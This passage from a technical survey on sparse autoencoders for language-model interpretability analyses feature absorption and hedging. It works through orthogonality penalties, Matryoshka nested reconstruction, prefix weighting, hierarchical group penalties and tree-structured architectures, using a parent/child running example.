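Averaging over latents may explain part of what remains, because it puts little weight on any one pair. In the twelve-feature BatchTopK example, where absorption reduces the error from 0.14 to zero, a weight of 0.25 averaged over twelve latents would only lower $\delta$ from 1 to 0.92. Korznikov and colleagues also found slightly more absorption when they used more groups, which makes a parent and child less likely to share a group.

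Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, penalize the sum of squared dot products between decoder vectors, aiming to change one concept in a model without disturbing others. Their decoder vectors overlapped most without the penalty, so the vectors don't become perpendicular by themselves. The penalty didn't hurt the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems. But they fine-tuned the language model around the finished decoder, so the model could adapt to whatever directions the penalty had produced. Their result therefore doesn't show whether those directions matched the original model's features.

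Some evidence suggests that too strong a penalty does damage. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trains a small second autoencoder to reconstruct the main autoencoder's decoder vectors, and penalizes vectors that the second one reconstructs easily. On GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5% and raised squared error by 9.3%. The strongest setting raised the error by 13% to 20% and the correlation by about 3%. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing vectors apart even where their overlap reflects real structure in the data.

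A smaller correlation between when latents fire is also a poor sign of reduced absorption. In the running example, the correlation between the parent and child latents is 0.40 in the separate code, where both fire on every dog. In the absorbed code they never fire together and the correlation is $-0.11$, so choosing the autoencoder with the smaller correlation would select the absorbed code.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, object that OrtSAE acts only on decoder vectors, while absorption is defined by when latents fire. For each latent and its most similar neighbor, their penalty adds the L2 norms of the two latents' activations over a batch and multiplies the sum by the squared cosine between the decoder vectors.

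The activation part reverses the L1 penalty's preference, but only between the two extremes. With activations averaged over inputs instead of summed, it is 0.724 for the separate code in the running example and 0.763 for the absorbed code. It is lowest in between, at 0.707 when $\delta$ is one third, so on its own it would favor partial absorption. Jin and colleagues likewise give a minimum degree of absorption above which their penalty is sure to discourage it, and found that 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs in their trained autoencoders met this condition. Below that level, the penalty relies on the squared cosine to discourage absorption. The squared cosine makes the whole penalty zero for perpendicular vectors, but it also brings back the weaknesses of a squared-cosine penalty.

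## Nested reconstruction: Matryoshka autoencoders and hedging

Absorption does not increase the full reconstruction error, because the child latent always fires on dogs and adds the missing parent direction. A Matryoshka autoencoder must also reconstruct each input from smaller subsets of its latents, and some of these contain the parent latent without the child latent. If the parent latent is off for dogs, those reconstructions leave out "animal". In the running example, this extra error removes nearly all of the reward for absorption. But training on the same reconstructions also rewards the parent latent for including some of "dog".

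### Several reconstructions from one set of latents

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named the method after Russian nesting dolls. The autoencoder has one encoder and one decoder, as usual, but its latents have an order. Training uses several lengths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last of which is the total number of latents. For each length $m$, the decoder reconstructs the input from the first $m$ latents alone:

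$$\hat{x}_m = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i .$$

The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 ,$$

together with whatever sparsity penalty or limit the autoencoder uses. The first $m$ latents form a *prefix*. The encoder runs only once per input, and each reconstruction adds the next block of latents to the previous one, so the extra cost is modest. With five prefixes, training took about 50% longer.

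Latents in the first prefix contribute to every reconstruction, so the loss is lowest when they represent directions that matter on many inputs. Later latents only have to improve on the earlier ones' reconstruction. This is meant to place general concepts early in the order and specific ones late.

The experimenter can fix the prefix lengths before training or draw new ones at random for every batch. The random draws favor short prefixes and always include the full set of latents. For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used fixed prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents because fixed lengths did slightly better in their tests.

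### What a gap now costs

Suppose the running example has the parent latent first and the child latent second, with one prefix containing only the parent latent and another containing both. Let $\beta$ be the weight on the first prefix's error, which is 1 in the standard method. On an animal that is not a dog, both prefixes reconstruct the input exactly in either code. The codes differ on dogs:

| Code | Error with the parent latent alone | Error with both latents | Active latents | Loss on a dog, $\beta = 1$, L0 penalty |
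|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 0 | 2 | $1 + 2\lambda$ |
| Absorbed | 2 | 0 | 1 | $2 + \lambda$ |

While the parent latent's decoder vector is $p$, it can't reconstruct $c$, so the first prefix has an error of at least 1. In the absorbed code the parent latent is off, so the first prefix also fails to reconstruct $p$. On each dog, absorption adds $\beta$ to the loss and removes a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$, so it lowers the loss only when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Without the prefix, absorption lowers the loss for any positive $\lambda$. At equal weights $\lambda$ would have to exceed 1, and a penalty that strong would make an ordinary autoencoder stop representing plain animals.

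In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) define the loss with a sparsity penalty for every prefix. The parent latent is then penalized twice, so absorption reduces the penalty by $\lambda(1 + \beta)$ per dog. With equal weights, this lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.5, which is still a very strong penalty.

BatchTopK has no $\lambda$, but the comparison is similar. In the twelve-feature example with a budget of 2, complete absorption reduced the full reconstruction error by 0.14 per input. If a prefix contains only the parent latent, absorption also adds an error of 1 to that prefix's reconstruction on the 24% of inputs that contain both features. At equal weights, this adds 0.24 per input, more than the 0.14 saved, so absorption now raises the total loss.

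An L1 penalty leaves a small remainder. At degree of absorption $\delta$, the first prefix reconstructs a dog as $(1-\delta)p$, with an error of $1 + \delta^2$. Using the original $\delta$ family and counting the penalty once, the loss on a dog changes by

$$-\lambda\delta + \beta\delta^2, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad \delta = \frac{\lambda}{2\beta} .$$

This is the formula for a child that sometimes appears alone, with $\beta p_{11}$ in place of the share of exceptions, so the prefix affects $\delta$ as if exceptions were $\beta$ times as common as inputs with both features. $\delta$ no longer depends on how often dogs occur, because the added reconstruction error and the reduced sparsity penalty occur on the same inputs. At the experiment's coefficient of 0.00003 and equal weights, $\delta$ is 0.000015, no larger than the amount by which an L1 penalty lowers activations anyway.

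### A planted tree

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on 20 binary features in 20 dimensions, arranged in a tree of parents and children with a separate probability for each link. They trained an ordinary autoencoder and a Matryoshka autoencoder, each with 20 latents, on 40,000 batches of 200 inputs. The Matryoshka autoencoder used ten random prefix lengths per batch.

When their children were present, parent latents switched off in the ordinary autoencoder but stayed on in the Matryoshka autoencoder, whose decoder vectors closely matched the planted directions. Training adjusted the sparsity penalty to bring the average number of active latents toward the true average number of active features, about 1.23. The ordinary autoencoder absorbed parents even though this target allowed enough active latents to represent parents and children separately.

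The latents still had small but nonzero cosine similarities with features they weren't supposed to represent. Random prefixes could explain some of this, since a given batch may have no prefix boundary between a parent and its child. But a more basic cause is visible in a simpler setting, where the dictionary has only one latent.

### A single latent does not learn the pure parent

The calculation of a gap's effect fixed the parent latent's decoder vector at $p$, but training does not. *Broken Latents* tested whether an autoencoder too narrow to represent the children would learn the parent alone. The autoencoder had one latent, and the data had four perpendicular features. The parent was active on 30% of inputs, each of two children on 40% of the parent's inputs, and an unrelated feature on 20% of all inputs.

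The latent learned the parent with both children mixed in and left out the unrelated feature. Tied and untied autoencoders gave almost the same result, and the untied one's encoder vector was nearly identical to its decoder vector. The latent fires on every input with the parent, so this isn't absorption, but its direction is wrong because it includes the children.

We can derive the mixture for the running example. For a single latent with a decoder vector $d$ of length 1 and no biases, the best activation on an input $x$ is $d \cdot x$, which leaves an error of $\|x\|^2 - (d \cdot x)^2$. Reconstruction is therefore best when $d$ maximizes

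$$0.20\,(d\cdot p)^2 + 0.05\,\big(d\cdot(p+c)\big)^2 .$$

If $d = \cos\varphi\, p + \sin\varphi\, c$ and $q$ is the share of animals that are dogs, the maximum is at

$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2q}{1-q} .$$

With $q = 0.2$, this gives an angle of about 13 degrees and $d \approx 0.97p + 0.23c$. The expected error is 0.038, compared with 0.050 for a latent that points exactly along $p$. Turning slightly toward $c$ makes the reconstruction of plain animals a little worse and the reconstruction of dogs better. For small angles, the loss on plain animals grows with the square of the angle while the improvement on dogs is proportional to the angle, so some mixing always helps.

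| Share of animals that are dogs | Best single direction | Error compared with the pure parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.00p + 0.01c$ | 1% lower |
| 5% | $1.00p + 0.05c$ | 5% lower |
| 20% | $0.97p + 0.23c$ | 24% lower |
| 50% | $0.85p + 0.53c$ | 62% lower |

The amount of a rare child mixed into the parent's latent is close to the fraction of the parent's appearances that include that child. *Broken Latents* similarly says the problem should be milder when the parent is active alone much more often than with any one child. A parent with many rare children may therefore have a fairly clean latent, though the small components from those children add up.

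The derivation also explains why the encoder and decoder vectors matched. The best activation is $d \cdot x$ on both kinds of input, and without biases only an encoder vector equal to $d$ produces it. For the two-child experiment, assuming the children fire independently and ignoring the unrelated feature, the same calculation gives a latent with 0.83 of the parent and 0.40 of each child.

### Hedging

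In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues called this effect hedging and studied it with one latent and two features. One of their settings uses the same rates as the running example. In that setting, the trained latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder, compared with the ratio of 0.24 given by the derivation.

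As in the five-latent experiment, the dictionary is too small, and squared error is lower when one latent reconstructs two correlated features imperfectly than when it reconstructs one perfectly and ignores the other. Hedging differs from absorption as follows:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What rewards it | The sparsity penalty or limit | Reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for the parent and one for the child | One for both |
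| Effect of a wider dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |
| Relation it requires | The child implies the parent | Any correlation |
| Child direction in the parent latent's encoder | Negative | Positive |
| Child direction in the parent latent's decoder | None | Positive |

The last two rows show how to tell absorption from hedging when the features are known. An absorbed parent latent subtracts the child feature, so it stays off on dogs, while a hedged one adds the child feature and fires more strongly on them.

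This symmetry also affects a check by Zhang and colleagues, who describe hedging as a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. They dismissed hedging as an explanation for their language-model results because the median cosine between the two vectors was 0.94. But a hedged latent in the running example has a cosine of exactly 1, so their check can't detect the kind of hedging that *Feature Hedging* defines.

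A stronger L1 penalty doesn't remove hedging between a parent and child. The child appears only when the parent latent is already on, so mixing the child's direction into that latent doesn't make it fire on more inputs. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss of a tied latent for directions between the two features, with the child present on a quarter or three quarters of the parent's inputs. In both cases the lowest loss lay between $p$ and $p + c$, and adding an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 didn't visibly move it. The calculated rotation of the best direction is less than 0.2 degrees.

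The sparsity penalty can prevent hedging when the features are only correlated. When the second feature was active on 20% of inputs containing the first and 10% of the others, the latent hedged at a penalty coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. Including the second feature makes the latent fire on inputs where only that feature is active, which raises the penalty. When the correlation was negative, the latent contained a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty didn't help. With two latents, the autoencoder learned both features correctly in either case, so these distortions come from the lack of a second latent.

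When the two features were independent, the latent contained none of the missing feature, but the decoder bias contained it at a strength of 0.2, its average activation. Chanin and colleagues suggest thinking of the bias as a feature that is always on, which makes it a parent of every other feature. A bias can supply a feature's average, which probably also explains why the latent in *Broken Latents* left out the unrelated feature.

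### Hedging in language models

Chanin and colleagues had to look for hedging indirectly in language models. If existing latents contain parts of features that have no latent of their own, adding latents for those features should remove those parts from the existing latents. In the running example, giving the child its own latent would move the parent latent's decoder vector from $0.97p + 0.23c$ back toward $p$, a change along $c$.

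They trained autoencoders, added 64 latents to a copy of each, and continued training the originals and the extended copies on the same text. They then compared the old latents' decoder vectors in the two versions, measured how much of the difference lay along the new latents' decoder vectors, and subtracted the amount expected for 64 random directions. They chose decoder vectors because absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder unchanged.

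On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they tested dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 latents. The measure was much higher for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it didn't reach zero at any size. In one case, a new latent responded to links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new one responded to the HTML attribute "rel", which is also used in links to other kinds of file. This looks like a parent latent losing the component of a child it had hedged, although the measure doesn't require the two concepts to be in a hierarchy.

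The dependence on width is a problem for Matryoshka autoencoders because each short prefix has to work as a narrow autoencoder. Training therefore pushes the prefix's latents to hedge, as it does in a small dictionary.

### The best nested code for the running example

The full reconstruction opposes this hedging, but it can't eliminate it. Suppose the parent latent again has a prefix to itself, and leave the sparsity penalty aside. If its decoder vector contains some of $c$, the reconstruction of a plain animal wrongly includes some "dog". The child latent can't subtract the excess, because its activation can't be negative and it must add $c$ on dogs. Plain animals therefore have an error in both reconstructions. Minimizing the total loss gives

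$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\beta}{1+\beta} .$$

At equal weights this halves the tangent, and the running example's decoder vectors become

$$d_p \approx 0.99p + 0.12c, \qquad d_c \approx -0.12p + 0.99c .$$

The parent latent fires at 0.99 on a plain animal and at 1.11 on a dog. That adds slightly too much of $p$ to the reconstruction of a dog, so the child latent subtracts a little. The total error is 0.044 per input, compared with 0.050 for the separate code. The separate code therefore doesn't minimize the nested loss, even without a sparsity penalty.

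Autoencoders trained on toy trees show these signs. Parent latents tend to fire slightly more strongly when a child is present, and child latents contain small negative amounts of the parent. Child latents also contain small negative amounts of one another, because a parent latent that includes a bit of every child adds some "cat" to the reconstruction of a dog, which the dog latent can remove.

Using every possible prefix in every batch would not solve this mixing. Some prefixes would still contain the parent latent but not the child latent, and in them the parent latent lowers the error by including some of the child. So random prefix lengths are not the main source of the mixing.

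Zhang and colleagues derive how nesting would shift their threshold for losing child latents if the first latent pointed exactly along the parent. They acknowledge that this condition needs an extra assumption. Minimizing reconstruction error alone doesn't meet it, because in their planted families, too, the best first direction includes part of every child.

### Weighting the prefixes

Hedging adds some of the child to the parent latent's encoder vector, and absorption subtracts some. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues proposed setting the weight $\beta$ of each prefix so that the two effects cancel. A weight of zero gives an ordinary autoencoder, and a very large weight makes the first prefix behave like a separate, narrow autoencoder.

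The table gives the lowest-loss solution for the running example with an L1 coefficient of 0.01, decoder vectors of length 1, and the penalty applied to each prefix.

| Prefix weight $\beta$ | Child direction in the parent latent's decoder | Child direction in its encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
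| Very large | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Even a weight of 0.05 removes most of the absorption. At about 0.15, absorption and hedging cancel in the encoder, and the parent latent fires equally strongly on dogs and other animals. The decoder still contains a little of the child, because absorption doesn't subtract anything there.

Chanin and colleagues tested this with a parent feature that was active on 25% of inputs and three child features, each active on 15% of the parent's inputs. The autoencoder had four latents, and its inner prefix contained only the parent latent. They started training from the correct solution, so the runs show which way each loss pulls the latents away from it. The parent latent's encoder picked up negative components of the child features when the prefix loss had zero weight, and positive components when the prefix loss alone trained the parent latent. A prefix weight of 0.25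 left the solution almost unchanged.

Equal children make this easy. For small $\lambda$, the amounts cancel in the encoder when

$$\frac{\lambda}{2\beta} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\beta}{1+\beta} .$$

The left side is the absorption term and the right side is the hedging term. Only the hedging term depends on how common the child is, so a rarer child needs a larger weight. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the weight needed is about 0.63 for a child active on 2% of the parent's inputs, 0.15 at 20%, and 0.07 at 50%.

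Chanin and colleagues found the same conflict when they gave the three children rates of 2%, 20% and 50%. The best single weight, about 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one, as the formula predicts. They suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but haven't tried it.

On Gemma 2 2B, they used five prefixes and multiplied the weight by a constant factor at each step inward. A factor of about 0.75, which gives the innermost prefix a weight of 0.32, did better than equal weights on several benchmarks. Bussmann and colleagues had tried weights proportional to the number of latents each prefix adds, but returned to equal weights because absorption increased. These results are compatible, because smaller inner weights should increase absorption, and a metric that counts only gaps doesn't measure the reduction in hedging.

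Bussmann and colleagues also stopped the larger reconstructions from influencing the earlier latents, which corresponds to a very large $\beta$. Absorption fell further when few latents were active, but other measures of latent quality got worse. More hedging would explain the worse results, though they didn't measure hedging.

### When no boundary separates parent and child

A boundary between the parent and child latents removes the sparsity reward for switching the parent off and adds a reconstruction reward for mixing the child into the parent. Neither change occurs if both latents are in the first prefix, because every reconstruction then contains both. Both codes reconstruct every input exactly, so any positive sparsity penalty again favors absorption. The penalty also favors absorption if both latents come after the last boundary, because the shorter prefixes contain neither latent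 and have the same error in both codes.

Fixed prefixes leave many pairs unprotected because no boundary separates them. On Gemma 2 2B, the first prefix has 2,048 latents with no boundary among them, and the last block has almost 35,000. A chain such as animal, bird and owl needs two boundaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise cautions that latents within a prefix can remain redundant or composed of several concepts. More boundaries should separate more pairs, and Bussmann and colleagues found more absorption with three prefixes than with five, and slightly less with ten. But ten prefixes also worsened reconstruction and automated interpretability scores.

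The order of the latents also matters. If the latent for dogs comes first, the later "animal" latent can stay off for dogs without raising the first prefix's error. The loss can favor a bad order when the child is common or strong. With features of equal strength and no sparsity penalty, this happens once dogs make up more than a third of animals. When dogs are half of all animals, the lowest-loss first latent is about $0.79p + 0.62c$ and fires on every animal. The second is about $0.62p - 0.79c$ and fires only on animals that are not dogs. No latent is specific to dogs, and the second has the same gap as an absorbed parent latent. In the running example, where dogs are a fifth of animals, this happens when the child is more than about 1.7 times as strong as the parent.

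Random prefixes can place a boundary between any two latents, but they rarely separate neighbors in a large dictionary. In the planted tree, with ten prefixes and 20 latents, a boundary separates two neighbors in about half of the batches on average. Bussmann and colleagues also tried up to ten random prefixes on dictionaries with about 16,000 latents, where this happens in about one batch in 1,800 on average. Over many batches, a boundary this rare acts roughly like a fixed boundary with a weight of 0.0006, so a larger L0 penalty would again reward absorption.

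## Penalties and architectures that represent the hierarchy

L1 and L0 penalties sum a separate term for each latent, regardless of the other latents. In the separate code, the penalty for a dog therefore counts both the "dog" latent and the "animal" latent, even though the first implies the second. Matryoshka training keeps this double penalty but makes absorption increase reconstruction error by more than it reduces the sparsity penalty. Other methods change the penalty itself, or build the autoencoder so that a child latent can't fire without its parent. Several stop rewarding complete absorption, but most still reward partial absorption or leave some parent-child pairs unprotected.

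### The running example in bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an autoencoder as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. The sender transmits the latent activations, and the better autoencoder needs fewer bits for the same reconstruction error. They call this MDL-SAE, after minimum description length.

In the running example each latent is either off or on at one fixed strength. A latent that is on for a share $\pi$ of inputs then needs an average of

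$$H(\pi) = -\pi \log_2 \pi - (1-\pi)\log_2(1-\pi)$$

bits per input. The table compares two ways of sending the two latents.

| Code | Parent latent on | Child latent on | Bits, each latent sent independently | Bits, child latent sent given the parent latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 25% | 5% | 0.81 + 0.29 = 1.10 | 0.81 + 0.18 = 0.99 |
| Absorbed | 20% | 5% | 0.72 + 0.29 = 1.01 | 0.72 + 0.27 = 0.99 |

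The absorbed code is 0.09 bits shorter than the separate code when the two latents are sent independently, but the codes are equally long when the child latent is sent conditionally on the parent latent. With conditional sending, the separate code needs to include the child latent only when the parent latent is on, which takes $0.25 \times H(0.2)$, or 0.18 bits. The absorbed code includes it only when the parent latent is off. Both totals equal the information in the three-way choice between no animal, a dog and another animal, which doesn't depend on how the latents divide it up.

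Ayonrinde and colleagues make the same argument with animals and birds, but they conclude that the hierarchical code is always shorter. They reach this conclusion because they code the hierarchical latents conditionally and the mutually exclusive ones independently, which in the running example gives lengths of 0.99 and 1.01. The difference disappears if the receiver also knows that the two absorbed latents never fire together, so the ideal code length is the same for both codes. A scheme that sends the child latent only when the parent latent is on would exclude the absorbed code, because that code turns the parent latent off for dogs and the dog latent would never be sent.

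Independent coding doesn't always favor absorption either. A latent takes the most bits to encode when it is on half the time, so silencing a very common parent when the child is present can make the message longer. With the parent on 80% of inputs and the child on 20%, the parent latent needs 0.72 bits in the separate code and 0.97 in the absorbed one. L1 and L0 penalties would still favor absorption in this case.

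In practice, Ayonrinde and colleagues add up the entropies of the individual latents, which treats the latents as independent. They also give a rougher upper bound of $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$ bits, where $B$ is the precision of one activation and $D$ is the number of latents. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, the bound is 1,405 bits per token. Because the bound is proportional to L0, each silenced parent latent saves about 22 bits, so absorption is rewarded just as it is under an L0 penalty.

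They use code length to choose among trained autoencoders and leave adding it to the training loss for later work. In a test on handwritten digits, they selected an autoencoder whose latents represented pen strokes over sparser ones that memorized whole digits and denser ones that represented small spots. That choice of width and sparsity is sensible, but the experiment doesn't test how parents and children behave.

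### Groups that follow the tree

Penalties that use conditional structure are older than sparse autoencoders. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, arrange the vectors of a dictionary in a tree and want a vector to be active only if all its ancestors are. For each vector they form a group that contains it and all its descendants. With one parent and one child, the groups are {parent, child} and {child}. The penalty can count the groups with at least one active member, or it can add up a norm of each group's activations:

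$$\Omega(z) = \|(z_p, z_c)\| + z_c .$$

Penalizing the number of active groups removes the reward for absorption. When the input is a dog, the child latent is on in both codes, so both groups count and the penalty is 2 whether or not the parent latent fires. Requiring the parent latent to be on whenever the child is has the same effect, since L0 is then 2 for either code. Because the two codes tie, even rare cases where the child appears without the parent are enough to favor the separate code.

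The norms behave differently. The following calculation is not in the paper. It uses the $\delta$ family with decoder vectors of length 1, so the activations on a dog are $1-\delta$ and $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. With the Euclidean norm, the cost on a dog is

$$\sqrt{(1-\delta)^2 + 1 + \delta^2} + \sqrt{1+\delta^2} ,$$

and with the maximum norm, which takes the larger of the two activations, it is $2\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. A plain animal costs 1 throughout.

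| Degree of absorption $\delta$ | L1 | Group count | Euclidean norms | Maximum norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2 | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| 0.31 | 1.74 | 2 | 2.30 | 2.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 2 | 2.34 | 2.24 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 2 | 2.52 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Under Euclidean norms, complete absorption has a higher penalty than the separate code, but the penalty is lowest at a $\delta$ of about 0.31. The parent latent's activation still adds to the norm of the first group, so reducing it slightly always lowers the penalty. Putting ten times as much weight on the child's own group lowers the best $\delta$ to about 0.06, but not to zero.

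Under maximum norms, the parent latent adds nothing to the penalty as long as its activation doesn't exceed the child's, and the separate code has the lowest penalty. Jenatton and colleagues cite a proof that this version is the convex envelope of the group count, roughly its closest convex approximation, which would explain why it behaves more like the count.

This result holds only when the parent is no stronger than the child. If a dog contains the animal direction at strength 2 and the dog direction at strength 1, the parent latent's activation sets the maximum, and moving some of it to the child latent lowers the penalty. The penalty falls from 3 to its minimum of 2.5 at $\delta = 0.75$, where both activations are 1.25. For a parent $r$ times as strong as its child, the best code moves a share $(1 - 1/r^2)/2$ of the parent to the child latent. That share is always below one half, so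 the parent latent stays on, but it may fire too weakly for a user to notice.

Jenatton and colleagues' method requires a tree specified in advance. When they also learn the dictionary, they fix the tree's shape, and training determines which vector goes in each position. They applied this to image patches and to text, where the learned topics became more specific further down the tree. Plascencia points out that this method builds the rule that a child implies its parent into the learner, whereas planted-feature experiments put the rule in the data and leave the learner unstructured. For a language model, the tree's shape is no better known than its contents.

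### Graded penalties without a tree

A simpler idea is to penalize general latents less than specific ones. Li and Ren, in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, divide the latents into five groups and halve the sparsity penalty from each group to the next. They call this an exponentially weighted group autoencoder (EWG-SAE) and report that it reduces absorption and reconstructs as well as the best existing methods.

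The arithmetic is a small change to the L1 calculation. If the parent latent has weight $\lambda_p$ and the child latent $\lambda_c$, a dog costs

$$\lambda_p(1-\delta) + \lambda_c\sqrt{1+\delta^2} .$$

The penalty's slope at the separate code is $-\lambda_p$, so a little absorption lowers the penalty however small the parent's weight $\lambda_p$ is. With $r = \lambda_p/\lambda_c$, the minimum is at $\delta = r/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or at $\delta = 1$ if that is smaller. The table gives penalties in units of $\lambda_c$.

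| How much lighter the parent's group is | $\lambda_p/\lambda_c$ | Separate | Absorbed | Lowest cost | $\delta$ at the lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group | 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| One halving | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.58 |
| Two halvings | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| Four halvings | 0.0625 | 1.06 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.06 |

The separate code has a lower penalty than complete absorption only if the parent is at least two groups away from its child. Under an L0 penalty with the same weights, complete absorption would always reduce the penalty by $\lambda_p$.

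The method stores no parent–child links and relies on parents ending up in the groups with lighter penalty weights. Training should encourage this, because a lighter weight reduces the total penalty most when it applies to the most active latents. But if a child is common or strong enough to end up in the lighter group instead of its parent, the graded penalty rewards absorption more than an ordinary penalty would.

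Li and Ren also report negative correlations between groups and interpret them as confirming that the latents are hierarchical. If these are correlations between activations, they suggest the opposite. In the running example, the parent and child latents are positively correlated in the separate code and negatively correlated in the absorbed one.

### A small autoencoder under each latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, give every latent of an ordinary TopK autoencoder a small autoencoder of its own. When the "animal" latent fires, the model projects the input onto that latent's own subspace of four or eight dimensions. The small autoencoder, which has 16 or 64 sublatents, then activates exactly one, such as "dog", and adds its output to the reconstruction. If the "animal" latent is off, none of its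 sublatents can fire.

Training minimizes the full reconstruction error plus 0.1 times the reconstruction error of the top-level latents alone. The loss also includes a small L1 penalty and a term that pushes each top-level encoder vector toward a right angle with the other latents' decoder vectors.

If "dog" is a sublatent of "animal", the reward for absorption nearly vanishes. The limit on active latents applies to the top level, so turning off the parent latent would not make room for the child, and it would turn the child off too. The parent latent could still fire weakly while the sublatent writes most of $p$, but that would add $0.1\,\delta^2$ to the top-level error on each dog. At the stated L1 coefficient of 0.001, the formula from nested reconstruction gives a best $\delta$ of about 0.005.

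But "dog" might instead get its own top-level latent. Suppose that latent writes $p + c$ and the "animal" latent stays off for dogs. Each dog input still activates one top-level latent, and the top level alone now reconstructs the input perfectly. When "dog" is a sublatent, the top level leaves out $c$, which adds 0.1 to the loss. The absorbed code therefore has the lower loss whenever the top level has a spare latent. The architecture protects only the parent-child pairs that training happens to split across the two levels, much as a Matryoshka autoencoder protects only pairs on opposite sides of a boundary.

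Even a protected parent latent has a distorted direction. Every active top-level latent gets one sublatent, so a second sublatent could specialize in animals other than dogs and correct the parent latent's errors on them. The full reconstruction then barely constrains the parent's decoder vector, and the top-level error pulls it to $0.97p + 0.23c$, the direction a one-latent dictionary would learn. In a Matryoshka prefix with the same weight of 0.1, the child's share would be only about 0.02. This calculation omits the small L1 and orthogonality terms.

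The published evidence comes from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Muchane and colleagues found that their autoencoder reconstructed activations better than TopK autoencoders with the same number of top-level latents, as expected given the added sublatents. On the first-letter test, absorption was lower and rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. They also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. English and French differed by an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary autoencoder, and the other language pairs improved by similar or larger amounts. If the count covered only top-level latents, some of this improvement may reflect fine distinctions moving to the sublatents.

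No one has to supply the tree, but it always has two levels, and every parent has the same number of children, only one of which can be active at a time. This suits mutually exclusive concepts, such as the possible breeds of a single dog. A picture of a dog and a cat would need a second top-level latent to represent both animals.

### Gating by a learned parent

*Tree SAE* allows deeper trees inside a single dictionary. It arranges the latents in layers and assigns each latent a parent, which is either a latent in an earlier layer or an imaginary root that is always active. It sets a latent's activation to zero unless its parent is active. The loss is nested as in a Matryoshka autoencoder, with a boundary after each layer.

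The gate stops the autoencoder from turning off the "animal" latent on dogs while the "dog" latent is on. But any positive activation opens the gate, so the "animal" latent could fire at 0.01 and the "dog" latent could supply the other 0.99 of $p$. The nested loss penalizes this, because the first layer alone would then miss most of the animal direction. The best nested code in the running example already has the parent latent on for every dog, so it satisfies the gate and still has its distortion, which is about 0.12 of $c$ in the parent latent's decoder.

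The paper's account of what makes a true parent and child bears on this too. Its authors looked at pairs in which the supposed parent fired whenever the child did. In one case the parent latent fired on a fifth of all tokens and had no evident meaning, so it covered nearly everything. In another, a latent for times of day and weekdays fired faintly on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", and so appeared to be the parent of a latent for politics. They add a second condition, which trains a linear classifier to find the child concept's direction $d^*$ and computes

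$$\min(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p) .$$

A high score means both decoder vectors help reconstruct the child concept. The politics latent fails because the time latent's decoder vector has little to do with politics.

The two conditions rule out accidental pairs but not partial absorption. In the running example, $d^*$ points along $p + c$, the full dog input. Its cosine with $p$ is 0.71, and its cosine with the child's decoder vector is 0.71 in the separate code and 1 in the absorbed code, so the score is 0.71 in both codes. Complete absorption fails the firing condition, but at any $\delta$ below 1 the parent latent still fires for every dog and the pair meets both conditions.

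The paper claims to prove that the nested loss either gives a high score or makes the parent latent learn the child concept directly. The proof covers only inputs that contain the child. On dogs alone, with perpendicular decoder vectors, its formula gives a loss of 0.5 for the separate code and zero for a parent latent that writes all of $p + c$, so the undesired outcome has the lower loss. In the running example, the inputs with other animals counteract this pressure on the parent latent, and the remaining pressure causes hedging.

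The method also has to learn the tree during training. Every few thousand steps, it reassigns child latents that have stopped firing to the parents with the largest accumulated error per child. This adds children where reconstruction is poor, which may not be where a concept has meaningful subtypes. In one comparison, 8% of the latents in one layer were dead without reassignment, and almost none were dead with it. The paper still lists dead latents as a limitation, along with learned pairs that fail its second condition.

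*Tree SAE* reports absorption about as low as in Matryoshka autoencoders, with better reconstruction, on GPT-2 small with about 24,600 latents. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time. A Matryoshka loss alone should produce most of the reduction in absorption, so the gate may mainly contribute the explicit links.

### Linking separate autoencoders

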